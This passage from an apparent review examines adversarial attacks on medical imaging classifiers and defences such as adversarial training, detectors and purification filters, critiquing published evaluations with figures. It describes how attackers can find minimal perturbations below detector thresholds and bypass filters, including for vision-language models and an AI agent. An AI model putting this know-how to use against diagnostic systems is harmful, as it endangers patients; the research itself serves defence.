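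They argue that missed attacks are less worrying, because perturbations too small to detect also do less harm. The MRI figures are a counterexample. At a perturbation size of 0.004, BIM already reversed almost every diagnosis, yet the random forest's error rate on the mixed test set was 29.1%, compared with 2.1% at 0.008. The clean scans were the same in both tests, so the extra 27 points were all missed attacks. Because attacked scans made up half the test set, the detector missed at least 54% of them, and nearly all of those had a changed diagnosis.

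ResNet-50 did much better at that budget on CT and mammograms, but an attacker could use a smaller budget. In the 2021 preprint, a budget of 0.002 did nearly as much damage to the CT and mammogram classifiers as larger budgets did. The most sensitive fifth of scans needed under 0.0003 for CT, 0.00025 for mammograms and 0.0006 for MRI. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can search for the smallest change that works on each scan and so stay as far below the detector's threshold as possible.

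Rounding limits how small such changes can be in practice. Saving a picture with 256 brightness levels rounds each value to the nearest level, which would erase any change smaller than about 0.002. But CT scanners commonly store 4,096 levels, and such a file could preserve changes of around 0.00025.

### Combining the two defences

Adversarial training works best against small perturbations and detection against large ones, so each might cover the other's weakness. Joel and colleagues tested this with the ResNet-50 detector, again on equal numbers of clean scans and scans attacked with BIM, at the single budget of 0.004. These are the resulting diagnostic accuracies:

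| Scan | No defence | Adversarial training | Detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.58% | 75.76% | 75.63% | 77.59% |
| Mammogram | 50.18% | 66.61% | 76.43% | 70.36% |
| Brain MRI | 50.00% | 87.88% | 74.07% | 79.99% |

The undefended models scored close to 50% because the attack reversed nearly all their answers, so they usually classified a scan correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. Both defences improved on that, but combining them beat the better single defence only on CT. The combination did worse than detection alone on mammograms and worse than adversarial training alone on MRI. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that combining the two may be more secure than using either alone.

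High scores are also easier to get with a detector. The researchers left attacked scans that the detector correctly flagged out of the score, but counted clean scans flagged by mistake as errors. A perfect detector would therefore score exactly the classifier's accuracy on clean scans, as happened on mammograms. An adversarially trained classifier without a detector had to diagnose the attacked scans as well. In a hospital, someone would still have to diagnose the patients whose scans the detector flagged.

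Under this scoring rule, the combined score of 70.36% on mammograms is the retrained classifier's accuracy on clean images, because the detector made no mistakes. The original classifier scored 76.43%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean mammograms by about six points. The retrained classifier scored 66.61% across the clean and attacked halves together, so it must have scored 62.86% on the attacked half.

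The same calculation is only approximate for CT, where the detector made a few mistakes. It gives about 78% on clean scans, slightly better than the original classifier, and about 74% on attacked ones. But the retrained CT classifier in the 2021 preprint scored only 68.9% against BIM at half that budget. The researchers may have trained the new classifier better. Or they may have tested it on scans made to fool the original classifier, as the paper's description of a single combined test set suggests. In that case the retrained classifiers were tested only against a transferred attack, which can make a network look far more robust than it is, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

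Joel and colleagues conclude that neither defence gives universal protection, and that doctors should closely supervise diagnostic software. But supervision has limits, since UPMC (2021) reported that falsified mammograms fooled radiologists as well as a diagnostic model.

They also acknowledge testing only one classifier design and only gradient-based white-box attacks. More seriously, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker with access to the detector could search for perturbations that fool both, and Yao and colleagues had defeated similar detectors without knowing which one was in use.

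The results show that detectors can work very well on CT scans and mammograms when the attacker ignores them, but not that defences work in radiology more generally. They also aren't evidence for domain-specific defences, because PGD training and pretrained detector networks are general methods that don't rely on the scan's fixed brightness scale or the position of the anatomy.

### Newer results for adversarial training

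The evidence for adversarial training has improved more than the evidence for detection. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports tests using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, about four times what Joel and colleagues used for the combined defences. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give every label equal weight. Ordinary classifiers fell to 0%. An adversarially trained classifier of organs in CT slices scored 73.7% on clean images and 67.9% under attack, while one for breast ultrasound scored 74.8% and 64.8%. The CT classifier lost the least of the five in the study, and one for microscope images of tissue lost the most, falling from 76.1% to 57.5%.

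This is better evidence than the 2022 results because the attack is stronger and allows larger perturbations. However, the images come from MedMNIST, a benchmark with original images of only 28 by 28 pixels, and recognising an organ is a different problem from deciding whether a nodule is malignant.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports an even better result in a narrower setting. The network looks for faint objects in CT images of a phantom, a test object that engineers scan instead of a patient when choosing scanner settings. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one family of white-box attacks to 7%, or 13% when training also covered locating the object, without reducing task performance. Phantoms vary far less than patients do, so the network has much less to learn.

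The loss of clean accuracy may be partly avoidable on real scans too. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant difference in diagnostic AUROC between ordinary and adversarially trained X-ray classifiers, provided that the training set was large and the network used separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images. Batch normalisation rescales the features inside a network using their average and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images. The VGG16 networks of Joel and colleagues had no batch normalisation layers, so applying this remedy would have required changing their design, and their dataset of 1,696 mammogram lesions was small.

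## Chest X-ray robustness measured across datasets and diseases

If standardised images help defenders anywhere, they should help with chest X-rays, which also have plentiful public data. The collections from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford University (CheXpert) and a Spanish hospital (PadChest) together hold about half a million images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) used all three to test whether a robustness result from one collection also holds on another. The researchers attacked seven classifiers that recognise 18 diseases. None had a defence, so the experiment measures the classifiers' own resistance to attack.

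### Sixteen earlier studies

Ghamizi and colleagues first reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, published from 2018 to 2021. Each paper used X-rays from a single dataset. Nine tested only one network design, and nine tested only a two-way diagnosis, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model. Fourteen used PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which can be strong, but ran them with few steps and small budgets.

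Seven of the papers tested a defence. Ghamizi and colleagues considered two of these strong, both forms of adversarial training, and the other five weak or already broken. So at the end of 2021, the peer-reviewed evidence on strong defences for chest X-rays came from two experiments, each with one network and one dataset.

They also argue that a two-way test overstates a classifier's robustness, because a classifier with many labels is easier to attack. Ma and colleagues had found a slight trend in the other direction, though PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time however many labels they used. Whether more labels make an attack easier probably depends on what counts as success. An attacker who needs to change any one of 18 answers has many chances, but dictating all 18 is harder than attacking a two-way classifier.

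### Several diseases on one X-ray

Ordinary robust accuracy counts only one label per image as correct. That works for a photograph of a cat, but a chest X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. If an attack only changes which of the two the classifier ranks first, the result may count as an error even though the classifier still detects both.

The correct labels are also uncertain. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a 1959 estimate that radiologists misread 32% of abnormal chest X-rays. CheXpert marks some findings as "uncertain", and researchers have to decide how to count them. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) counts an uncertain finding as present for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and oedema, but as absent for its other four labels. That rule determines whether an attack on such an X-ray counts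 as successful.

Errors also differ in harm. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment matters less than confusing two that need different ones.

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed two measures to deal with these problems. The first is k-accuracy, the overlap between the k highest true labels and the k highest predicted labels:

k-accuracy = |top k true labels ∩ top k predicted labels| / k

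The second is risk, which rises when an attack makes the classifier predict diseases that rarely occur together with its original answer:

risk = Σᵢ pᵢ · C(y*, i)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease i on the attacked X-ray, and y* is the disease the classifier ranked first before the attack. The weight C(y*, i) is large when diseases y* and i rarely appear together in the NIH labels.

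Suppose an X-ray shows infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and atelectasis, but no pneumothorax. In the NIH collection, infiltration often appears with atelectasis and rarely with pneumothorax. Let the weights for infiltration be 0 for itself, 0.2 for atelectasis and 0.8 for pneumothorax. The table gives invented predictions for the clean X-ray and three attacked versions.

| Version | Infiltration | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax | 2-accuracy | Risk |
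|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Order swapped | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 |
| False pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Everything hidden | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

The measures give sensible results for the first two attacks. Swapping the order of two real findings leaves 2-accuracy unchanged and adds little risk, while a false pneumothorax halves 2-accuracy and raises the risk to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76.

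Neither 2-accuracy nor risk reflects the damage done by the last attack, which lowers every probability to almost zero. A classifier that reports a disease only when its probability exceeds 0.5 would call the chest healthy. Yet 2-accuracy is perfect because the order of the probabilities has not changed, and risk is lower than on the clean X-ray. Ghamizi and colleagues themselves list missed diseases as one of the two main dangers in diagnosis. How rarely two diseases occur together is also a poor measure of harm, since they may still need the same treatment.

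Another problem is that k-accuracy is poorly defined when an X-ray shows fewer than k diseases. If k = 3 and only one disease is present, two of the "top three true labels" must be diseases the patient doesn't have, and the definition gives no sensible way to choose them. The same happens on a healthy chest even with k = 1. A perfect classifier could therefore get a low k-accuracy without any attack.

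### Results that changed with the dataset

Six of the seven classifiers were DenseNet-121 networks, a standard convolutional design. Five of these were each trained on a different dataset: NIH, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC or RSNA. The sixth DenseNet and the seventh classifier, a ResNet-50, were trained on a mixture of datasets. Ghamizi and colleagues drew 5,120 test images each from NIH, CheXpert and PadChest, and ran PGD with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255 and between 1 and 50 steps.

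The table shows the results of white-box attacks, mainly at a budget of 1/255 with 25 steps. Each cell gives the 1-accuracy, then the 3-accuracy, in per cent.

| Network and training data | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 13.8 / 21.4 | 34.4 / 43.0 | 3.3 / 13.9 |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 1.6 / 6.3 | 0.9 / 9.0 | 1.3 / 19.5 |
| DenseNet, PadChest | 8.3 / 34.9 | 11.8 / 22.7 | 12.1 / 53.6 |
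| DenseNet, MIMIC | 8.2 / 27.9 | 5.7 / 40.8 | 17.5 / 49.3 |
| DenseNet, RSNA | 8.1 / 21.2 | 5.4 / 17.0 | 7.2 / 16.4 |
| DenseNet, mixture | 4.8 / 32.1 | 5.6 / 19.1 | 8.6 / 37.7 |
| ResNet, mixture | 3.3 / 22.3 | 2.6 / 30.9 | 11.4 / 39.3 |

Almost any of these classifiers can look good or bad depending on the test. On NIH images, the NIH-trained network has the highest 1-accuracy but only the fifth-highest 3-accuracy. On PadChest images, its 3-accuracy is the lowest. The ResNet does better than the DenseNet trained on the same data when tested on PadChest images, but worse on NIH images. Classifiers also do not always score higher on the collection they were trained on, since the NIH-trained network scored higher on CheXpert images than on NIH images.

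Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that some of the classifiers are resilient, and that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD are "far from true". But even the best classifiers scored low. Ranking the 18 diseases at random would give a 1-accuracy of 5.6% (1/18) and a 3-accuracy of 16.7% (3/18). Most of the 1-accuracies in the table are within a few points of chance, and the CheXpert-trained network is well below chance.

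There is also no k-accuracy for clean images to compare these scores with, though the transferred attacks suggest what it might be. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the NIH-trained network with images made on each of the other five DenseNets, its 1-accuracy was always between 15.7% and 15.8%. For the CheXpert-trained network, the range was 1.3% to 1.4%. If the transferred attacks had lowered accuracy much, some substitutes should have worked better than others. More likely, a perturbation of one brightness level made for a different network changed almost nothing, and these scores are close to the ones on clean images. The paper describes the NIH-trained network as ten times more robust than the CheXpert-trained one, but most of that gap may have existed before the attack.

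The white-box attack was sometimes weaker than the transferred ones. The DenseNet trained on the mixture had a 1-accuracy of 4.8% when the attacker used the DenseNet's own parameters, but at most 2.5% when the attacker used another network's. The 2018 audit of defences lists this as one of the signs of a faulty test.

### Whether a stronger attack changes the finding

When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, 3-accuracy fell from 34.6% to 13%, which is below chance, but 1-accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A well-run attack should not produce that rise, because an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller perturbation. Ghamizi and colleagues suspected that 25 steps were too few, but at the smallest budget, going from 5 steps to 50 made little difference. The choice of loss may matter more, because PGD raises the total loss over all 18 labels, which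 does not always push the correct disease out of first place.

A targeted version of PGD, which steers the classifier towards the diseases least likely to occur with its original answer, reduced the 1-accuracy of the NIH-trained network from 13.8% to 2.7% and the 3-accuracy of the DenseNet trained on the mixture from 32.1% to 11.1%. The RSNA-trained network fell to 0% on both measures. An attacker who will accept any error can also use this attack, so if both attacks had the same budget, the earlier scores were too high and the apparent resilience came mostly from using a weaker attack.

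The ranking under the targeted attack still depends on the measure used. The RSNA-trained network was the most robust of the six by the squared change in its predicted probabilities, even though no correct label remained in its top three predictions.

### What two defences recovered in 2020

Rao and colleagues compared defences on CheXpert three years earlier, using AUROC averaged over six labels. Their undefended DenseNet-121 scored 0.878 on clean images and 0.027 under white-box PGD, but the perturbation budget was 0.3, far too large to go unnoticed.

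The experiments covered two defences, alone and combined. Adversarial training used ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Pixel deflection, which needs no retraining, replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image. The table compares the two defences separately, using DenseNet-121. The momentum attack is a version of PGD that carries part of each step into the next.

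| Defence | Source of the attacked images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The defended network | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.804 |
| Adversarial training | An undefended DenseNet | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.817 |
| Pixel deflection | An undefended DenseNet | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.681 |

Adversarial training barely reduced performance on clean images and kept the AUROC above 0.8 even when the attacker had the defended network's parameters. But the test attacks were very similar to the one used in training, and AUROC dropped sharply as the attack budget grew.

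Pixel deflection lowered the AUROC on clean images by 0.175, more than the further 0.02 or so lost to the attacks. The attacks were not adaptive, because the attacker targeted the network without the deflection step.

Rao and colleagues recommended the combination, which stayed steady as the attack budget grew and overtook adversarial training at a budget of about 0.03. But the comparison was uneven in the combination's favour, because they attacked the adversarially trained network directly and tested the combination only with images made for an undefended network. Adversarial training alone also looks better against such images than under direct attack, as the table shows. Several randomised defences had also seemed steady until the 2018 audit showed otherwise.

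Adversarial training can also fail against attacks of a different type. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey, describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any X-ray. This pattern fooled pneumonia classifiers more than 80% of the time, and adversarial retraining did little to stop it.

### Recent defences and a second hospital's X-rays

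A hospital also needs a defence that works on its own equipment. Fewer than 6% of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging software tested it on outside data, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The paper's defence, RTDA, is meant to handle both attacks and changes in image quality. It trains the network to classify attacked images and penalises it for giving different answers for the clean, attacked and artificially altered versions of the same image. The alterations include contrast changes chosen for each kind of scan. X-rays and mammograms get higher contrast, while ultrasound images get both higher and lower contrast, because pressing the probe too hard can reduce contrast.

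RTDA is a small step towards a domain-specific defence, but it improved on ordinary adversarial training only for contrast changes, not for attacks. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used 6,432 chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, and attacked each trained network with 20-step PGD. At larger attack budgets, ordinary adversarial training beat RTDA by three to five percentage points. When they raised the contrast of the X-rays, the adversarially trained network's predictions became much less reliable, while RTDA coped with both the attacks and the contrast change. But RTDA's training had included the same contrast change. Nobody tested it on X-rays from a second hospital, which would differ in ways its designers had not chosen.

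Adversarial training gave a much weaker result in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. An undefended multi-disease classifier had an AUROC of 0.799 on clean images, 0.496 under PGD and 0.444 under the paper's own image-generator attack. When attacked images made up 75% of the adversarial training mix, AUROC rose to 0.599 under PGD and 0.536 under the generator attack. The researchers trained on attacked images made in advance instead of making new ones at every update, which may explain part of the difference from Rao's result.

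The attack results are also hard to interpret. In the two-way test, PGD lowered the AUROC of an undefended ResNet only from 0.756 to 0.745. Finlayson and colleagues had reduced the AUROC of a similar network to zero, so PGD was probably not running at full strength. The attack that generated images sometimes altered them too much. A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the two-way images, but for only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. When the clinician's reading changed, a classifier that also changed its answer wasn't clearly wrong. The researchers leave tests across hospitals and scanners to future work.

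Some recent tests are even weaker. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* retrains its classifier on FGSM images alone. The limits of this kind of retraining were known by 2017. The paper also says nobody had tested such attacks on COVID-19 classifiers, although the review by Ghamizi and colleagues lists five papers that had. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* uses a second network to rebuild each X-ray before diagnosis. Even against black-box attacks, this defence regained at most 16 percentage points of accuracy, while PGD had removed up to 67.

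### Pretrained medical models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and adapt it to medicine. Many of these are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) adapted general vision-language models using about 71,000 pairs of medical images and questions, including 6,301 on X-rays. The researchers attacked the model with PGD both while it learned from worked answers and while it learned by trial and error from a score for its reasoning. They then added randomised smoothing.

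Averaged across all eight kinds of image, a model adapted without the defence answered 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD. With the defence, accuracy under PGD was 84.45%. X-rays made up only 9% of the test questions, so this average may not reflect accuracy on X-rays.

The 25% is also suspicious because guessing would give the same result on questions with four possible answers, whereas a strong white-box attack usually pushes an undefended model far below chance. An attack that only reduces accuracy to chance may also miss errors in the defended model. As the paper defines it, PGD follows the gradient of the model without the smoothing step, so it is an adaptive attack on the adversarial training but not on the whole defence. Pramana and colleagues took images from 73 public datasets and split them 80:20 into training and test sets for each kind of image.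 Testing on this split does not show how the model would perform on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data.

Two other papers on pretrained medical models address different threats. *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise in Pre-trained Medical Vision-Language Models* (2024) tries to repair models pretrained on attacked images and captions, not to protect them from attacked scans later. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests 40 kinds of image change, 28 of them specific to medicine. When answering questions without extra training, medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. This suggests that medical training helps with poor image quality, but the benchmark doesn't test changes that an attacker has optimised to cause errors.

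Certified defences could settle the argument about attack strength, but *CalCErt* (2026) says research on them in medical imaging has only just begun. It also notes that randomised smoothing guarantees the predicted label but not the model's confidence in it. This gap is serious for chest X-rays because an attacker could leave pneumothorax as the most likely finding, as the guarantee requires, yet make its probability too low to trigger an alert.

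## Cleaning images before diagnosis: skin lesions and thyroid ultrasound

Purification is the easiest defence to tailor to one kind of image. The hospital keeps its classifier and filters images before they reach it, and the filter's designer can decide which features of a mole or a scan it must preserve. Graese and colleagues turned handwritten digits pure black and white, which worked because it removed almost nothing that mattered. Doing the same to skin photographs or ultrasound scans would remove information that matters, so researchers have had to combine noise, smoothing and averaging.

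### A filter for skin lesions

Wang, Li and Shen (2022), in *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism*, proposed a filter for dermoscopy images, MDDA for short. It drowns the attacker's pattern in random noise, then removes the noise and, with luck, the pattern too. Strong noise is hard to remove in one go, so MDDA adds and removes it in smaller doses, at four image sizes:

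1. Make copies of the image at a quarter, half and twice its width and height, and keep the original as well.
2. Add random noise to all four versions.
3. Smooth each version to take the noise out again.
4. Average each version with the versions nearest to it in size, resized to match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The experiments used three or five rounds.
6. Return all four versions to the original size and average them into one cleaned image.

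The smoothing in step 3 is called total variation denoising. Given a noisy image x, it looks for the image x′ that minimises

Σ ( |x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| + |x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| ) + (γ/2) · Σ ( x′ᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ )²

The first sum adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, the second penalises differences from the noisy image, and γ sets the balance between them. In a row of 101 pixels, brightness that alternates between 0.48 and 0.52 from pixel to pixel adds 100 × 0.04 = 4 to the first sum, while a single edge from 0.3 to 0.7 adds only 0.4. The smoothing therefore flattens small fluctuations and mostly keeps edges.

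Wang and colleagues used several sizes because they hoped to preserve the lesion's texture and shape, which skin diagnosis depends on. This is the only part of the method fitted to skin. MDDA does not use skin colour, hair or the lesion's position, and it would run unchanged on a chest X-ray.

The test of MDDA used a ResNet-50 classifier and ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopy images covering eight diagnoses. The table compares MDDA with two general filters. One is a super-resolution network, which enlarges the image and fills in detail, and the other is a network trained to remove perturbations.

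| Cleaning | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 6/255 | AutoAttack, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Super-resolution | 79.1% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Trained purifier | 52.8% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| MDDA, five rounds | 69.1% | 62.3% | 64.3% | – | – |
| MDDA, three rounds | 65.7% | – | – | 53.0% | 53.6% |

MDDA beat both filters by a wide margin under these attacks. It also worked when the attacker built the images on the ResNet-50 and used them against a different network, MobileNetV2. At a budget of 6/255, cleaning raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 24–33% to 56–58%.

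But the attacker did not know about the cleaning. Wang and colleagues call their main attacks white-box, which is true only of the classifier. They computed the perturbations on the unprotected network and then cleaned the attacked images. They report no attack through the cleaning step. At 6/255, the one-step FGSM attack hurt MDDA most, leaving 46.1% accuracy. This fits the explanation, because a one-step attack doing the most damage is one of the 2018 audit's warning signs.

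The accuracies are also less impressive than they look. About 51% of the images in ISIC 2019 show ordinary moles, so a program that called every lesion a mole would score only two percentage points lower than MDDA does under PGD at 6/255.

On clean images, MDDA would cause between 129 and 163 extra mistakes per thousand patients. More noise improved the defence but lowered clean accuracy, so Wang and colleagues chose a noise level that kept clean accuracy at 65% or above, which they considered comparable to doctors on the same kind of task. They also picked the number of rounds separately for each attack budget, which a hospital could not do because it would not know the attacker's budget.

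### Thyroid ultrasound

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and builds an image from the echoes. Echoes from tiny structures interfere with one another, which gives the image a natural grain called speckle. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) designed two attacks based on how ultrasound images look, then tried three ways of cleaning the images.

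The network's task was to outline nodules, which are lumps in the thyroid gland, not to decide whether they were cancerous. The Dice coefficient measured how closely its outlines matched a radiologist's. It is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the area inside the network's outline and B the area inside the radiologist's. If each area covers 1,000 pixels and they share 760, the coefficient is 0.76, which was also the network's average on clean scans. The images all came from Stanford and covered 192 nodules, 31 of which were for testing. Dietrich and McShannon attacked one frame for each test nodule.

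The speckle attack adds extra grain around the edge of the network's outline, where it is most likely to move the boundary. The frequency attack treats the image as a sum of repeating light and dark patterns, from those that repeat only a few times across the image and form broad shapes to those that repeat very often and form the finest grain. It shifts the patterns in between, which carry much of the tissue's texture.

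Both were black-box attacks, in which the attacker could submit 500 versions of each image and see the outlines the model returned. The attacker could also measure progress against the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have.

The three defences were all general. One averaged the network's answers over five randomly resized and blurred copies. Another applied a fixed blur followed by a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The last made five copies with random shifts, blur, noise and brightness, and gave more weight to the pixels on which the answers agreed. These are the average Dice coefficients:

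| Cleaning | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random resizing and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of five copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Against the speckle attack, the fixed filter recovered about 36% of the lost performance and the other two defences about 29% and 28%. Against the frequency attack, none of the improvements was statistically significant. Dietrich and McShannon call that result inconclusive, because with 31 images they had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as the ones they saw. Their confidence interval for random resizing runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07, and a gain of 0.07 would reverse more than half of the loss from the frequency attack.

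Unlike MDDA, these filters did not lower the overall score on clean images, here the Dice coefficient, but the fixed filter did make the network draw larger outlines. The network found 81% of the nodule's area instead of 76%, while the share of the outlined area that was nodule fell from 81% to 76%. The typical worst boundary error also grew, from 33 to 41 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, though this figure varied a lot between scans. Under the frequency attack, the filter again made the network find more of the nodule and include more healthy tissue, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the Dice coefficient.

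Knowledge of ultrasound seems to have helped the attacker. A generic attack with the same 500 tries lowered the Dice coefficient by only 0.01, compared with 0.29 for the speckle attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the generic attack's perturbations were only about a twentieth as large in Euclidean length. The speckle attack could also change a single pixel by 0.27, or about 69 brightness levels, far above the limits in the skin experiment. Dietrich and McShannon computed high similarity scores between the original and attacked scans, but did not ask radiologists whether they could see the difference.

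As in the skin experiment, the attacker did not adapt to the defences. Dietrich and McShannon made the attacked images once, against the undefended network, and tested every defence on those images. They acknowledge that attacks designed around the defences could do more damage, and that scanners from other manufacturers produce different speckle.

### Voting over noisy copies

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) tested one cleaning method on both radiology and skin images. For each image, the method makes 10,000 copies with different random noise, filters and classifies each copy, and returns the most common diagnosis. It gives no answer if that diagnosis is not significantly more common than the second most common one. The best noise in most tests was "salt and pepper", which turns random pixels black or white, and the best filter was again the median.

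The method resembles the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, but it does not come with the same guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that the copies will probably produce the same winner as unlimited copies would. They do not prove a limit on how much an attacker can change the vote.

The radiology test used chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, viral pneumonia or neither, at 224 by 224 pixels. The skin test used DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 dermoscopy images covering seven diagnoses, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The table shows accuracy before and after a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

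| Classifier and images | Undefended, clean | Undefended, PGD | MedRDF, clean | MedRDF, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, chest X-rays | 94.4% | 0% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 92.6% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-18, skin | 74.1% | 0% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50, skin | 73.0% | 0.9% | 68.7% | 66.4% |

MedRDF lost less accuracy on X-rays than on skin images, but the X-rays also had 64 times as many pixels and fewer than half as many possible diagnoses, so the body part may not explain the difference. About two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles, so the scores of 64% to 69% are close to what a program would get by calling every image a mole.

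The defence needed both the noise and the filter. Under the same attack, the ResNet-18 on X-rays had 0% accuracy with the median filter alone and 21.2% with salt-and-pepper noise alone.

Xu and colleagues also turned the winning diagnosis's lead in votes into a confidence score for doctors. With three possible diagnoses, the default threshold is a lead of a third of the votes. On clean X-rays, a ResNet-50 with MedRDF fell below the threshold for 7.8% of patients, and those cases included about 84% of its mistakes. Processing the 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per X-ray.

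The robust accuracies are hard to believe, because attacked images were sometimes easier to classify than clean ones. On skin images, the ResNet-50 with MedRDF scored 68.7% without an attack and 78.5% under a seven-step PGD attack. In another test, with heavier noise on the X-rays, accuracy rose from 77.4% on clean images to 89.4% under an attack with a budget of 16/255. An attacker who could see the outcome of the vote would have kept accuracy lower by leaving the images unchanged. In the X-ray test, this could happen because Xu and colleagues generated the attacked images against the ResNet-50 alone, without the noise, filter or vote.

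### What a filter removes along with the attack

Cleaning medical images is risky because it can remove signs of disease along with the attacker's noise. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, so the median comes from the background and the line disappears. The filter removes the attacker's fine-grained noise for the same reason.

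Xu and colleagues raise this objection to other researchers' filters. They argue that resizing or compressing an everyday photograph does little harm, because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, but that doing so to a medical image can easily erase a small lesion. In their comparison, random resizing and padding lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean X-rays from 92.6% to 53.0%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the network had never trained on images of that size.

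How much filtering harms performance depends on the task as well as the filter. Smoothing barely changed the Dice coefficient for thyroid nodules, probably because an outline depends on broad shapes. MDDA lowered the skin classifier's score by at least 13 points, and telling a melanoma from a mole can depend on fine texture. The same blur might have been much more harmful if Dietrich and McShannon had used the network to classify nodules as benign or malignant.

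A weaker filter would preserve more of the detail but also more of the perturbation, and an attacker can make the perturbation resemble the detail. The frequency attack nearly did this by altering the same range of patterns that carries tissue texture.

One alternative is to train a filter on the kind of image it will clean, so that it learns which details belong in such images. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* did this for chest X-rays, using 3,000 clean images from children. Its defence was more domain-specific than MDDA or MedRDF but, as described earlier, regained little of the accuracy lost to PGD.

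### Attackers who know about the filter

None of the skin, thyroid or MedRDF experiments shows how its filter would do against an adaptive attacker, but similar filters have done poorly in tests elsewhere. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two filters, JPEG compression and added noise, on pages shown to an AI agent. Accuracy under attack was about 40% with either filter when the attacker did not know about it, but fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise when the attacker did. The denoiser that Levy and colleagues evaded on chest X-rays did no better.

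*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why simple filters are easy to get past. Blurring and compression leave most of the image as it was, so an attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient and still get a useful direction. This works much less well on diffusion purifiers, which rebuild the image and change it considerably even when it is clean.

Diffusion purifiers looked robust for longer because they are harder to attack properly. The attacker needs the gradient through the whole rebuilding process, which runs a large network many times and can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues computed this gradient with a method that saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed it directly through a shorter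 version of the process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They also averaged it over 20 random runs at each step of the attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8% for Nie's purifier and from 75.6% to 24.1% for another diffusion purifier.

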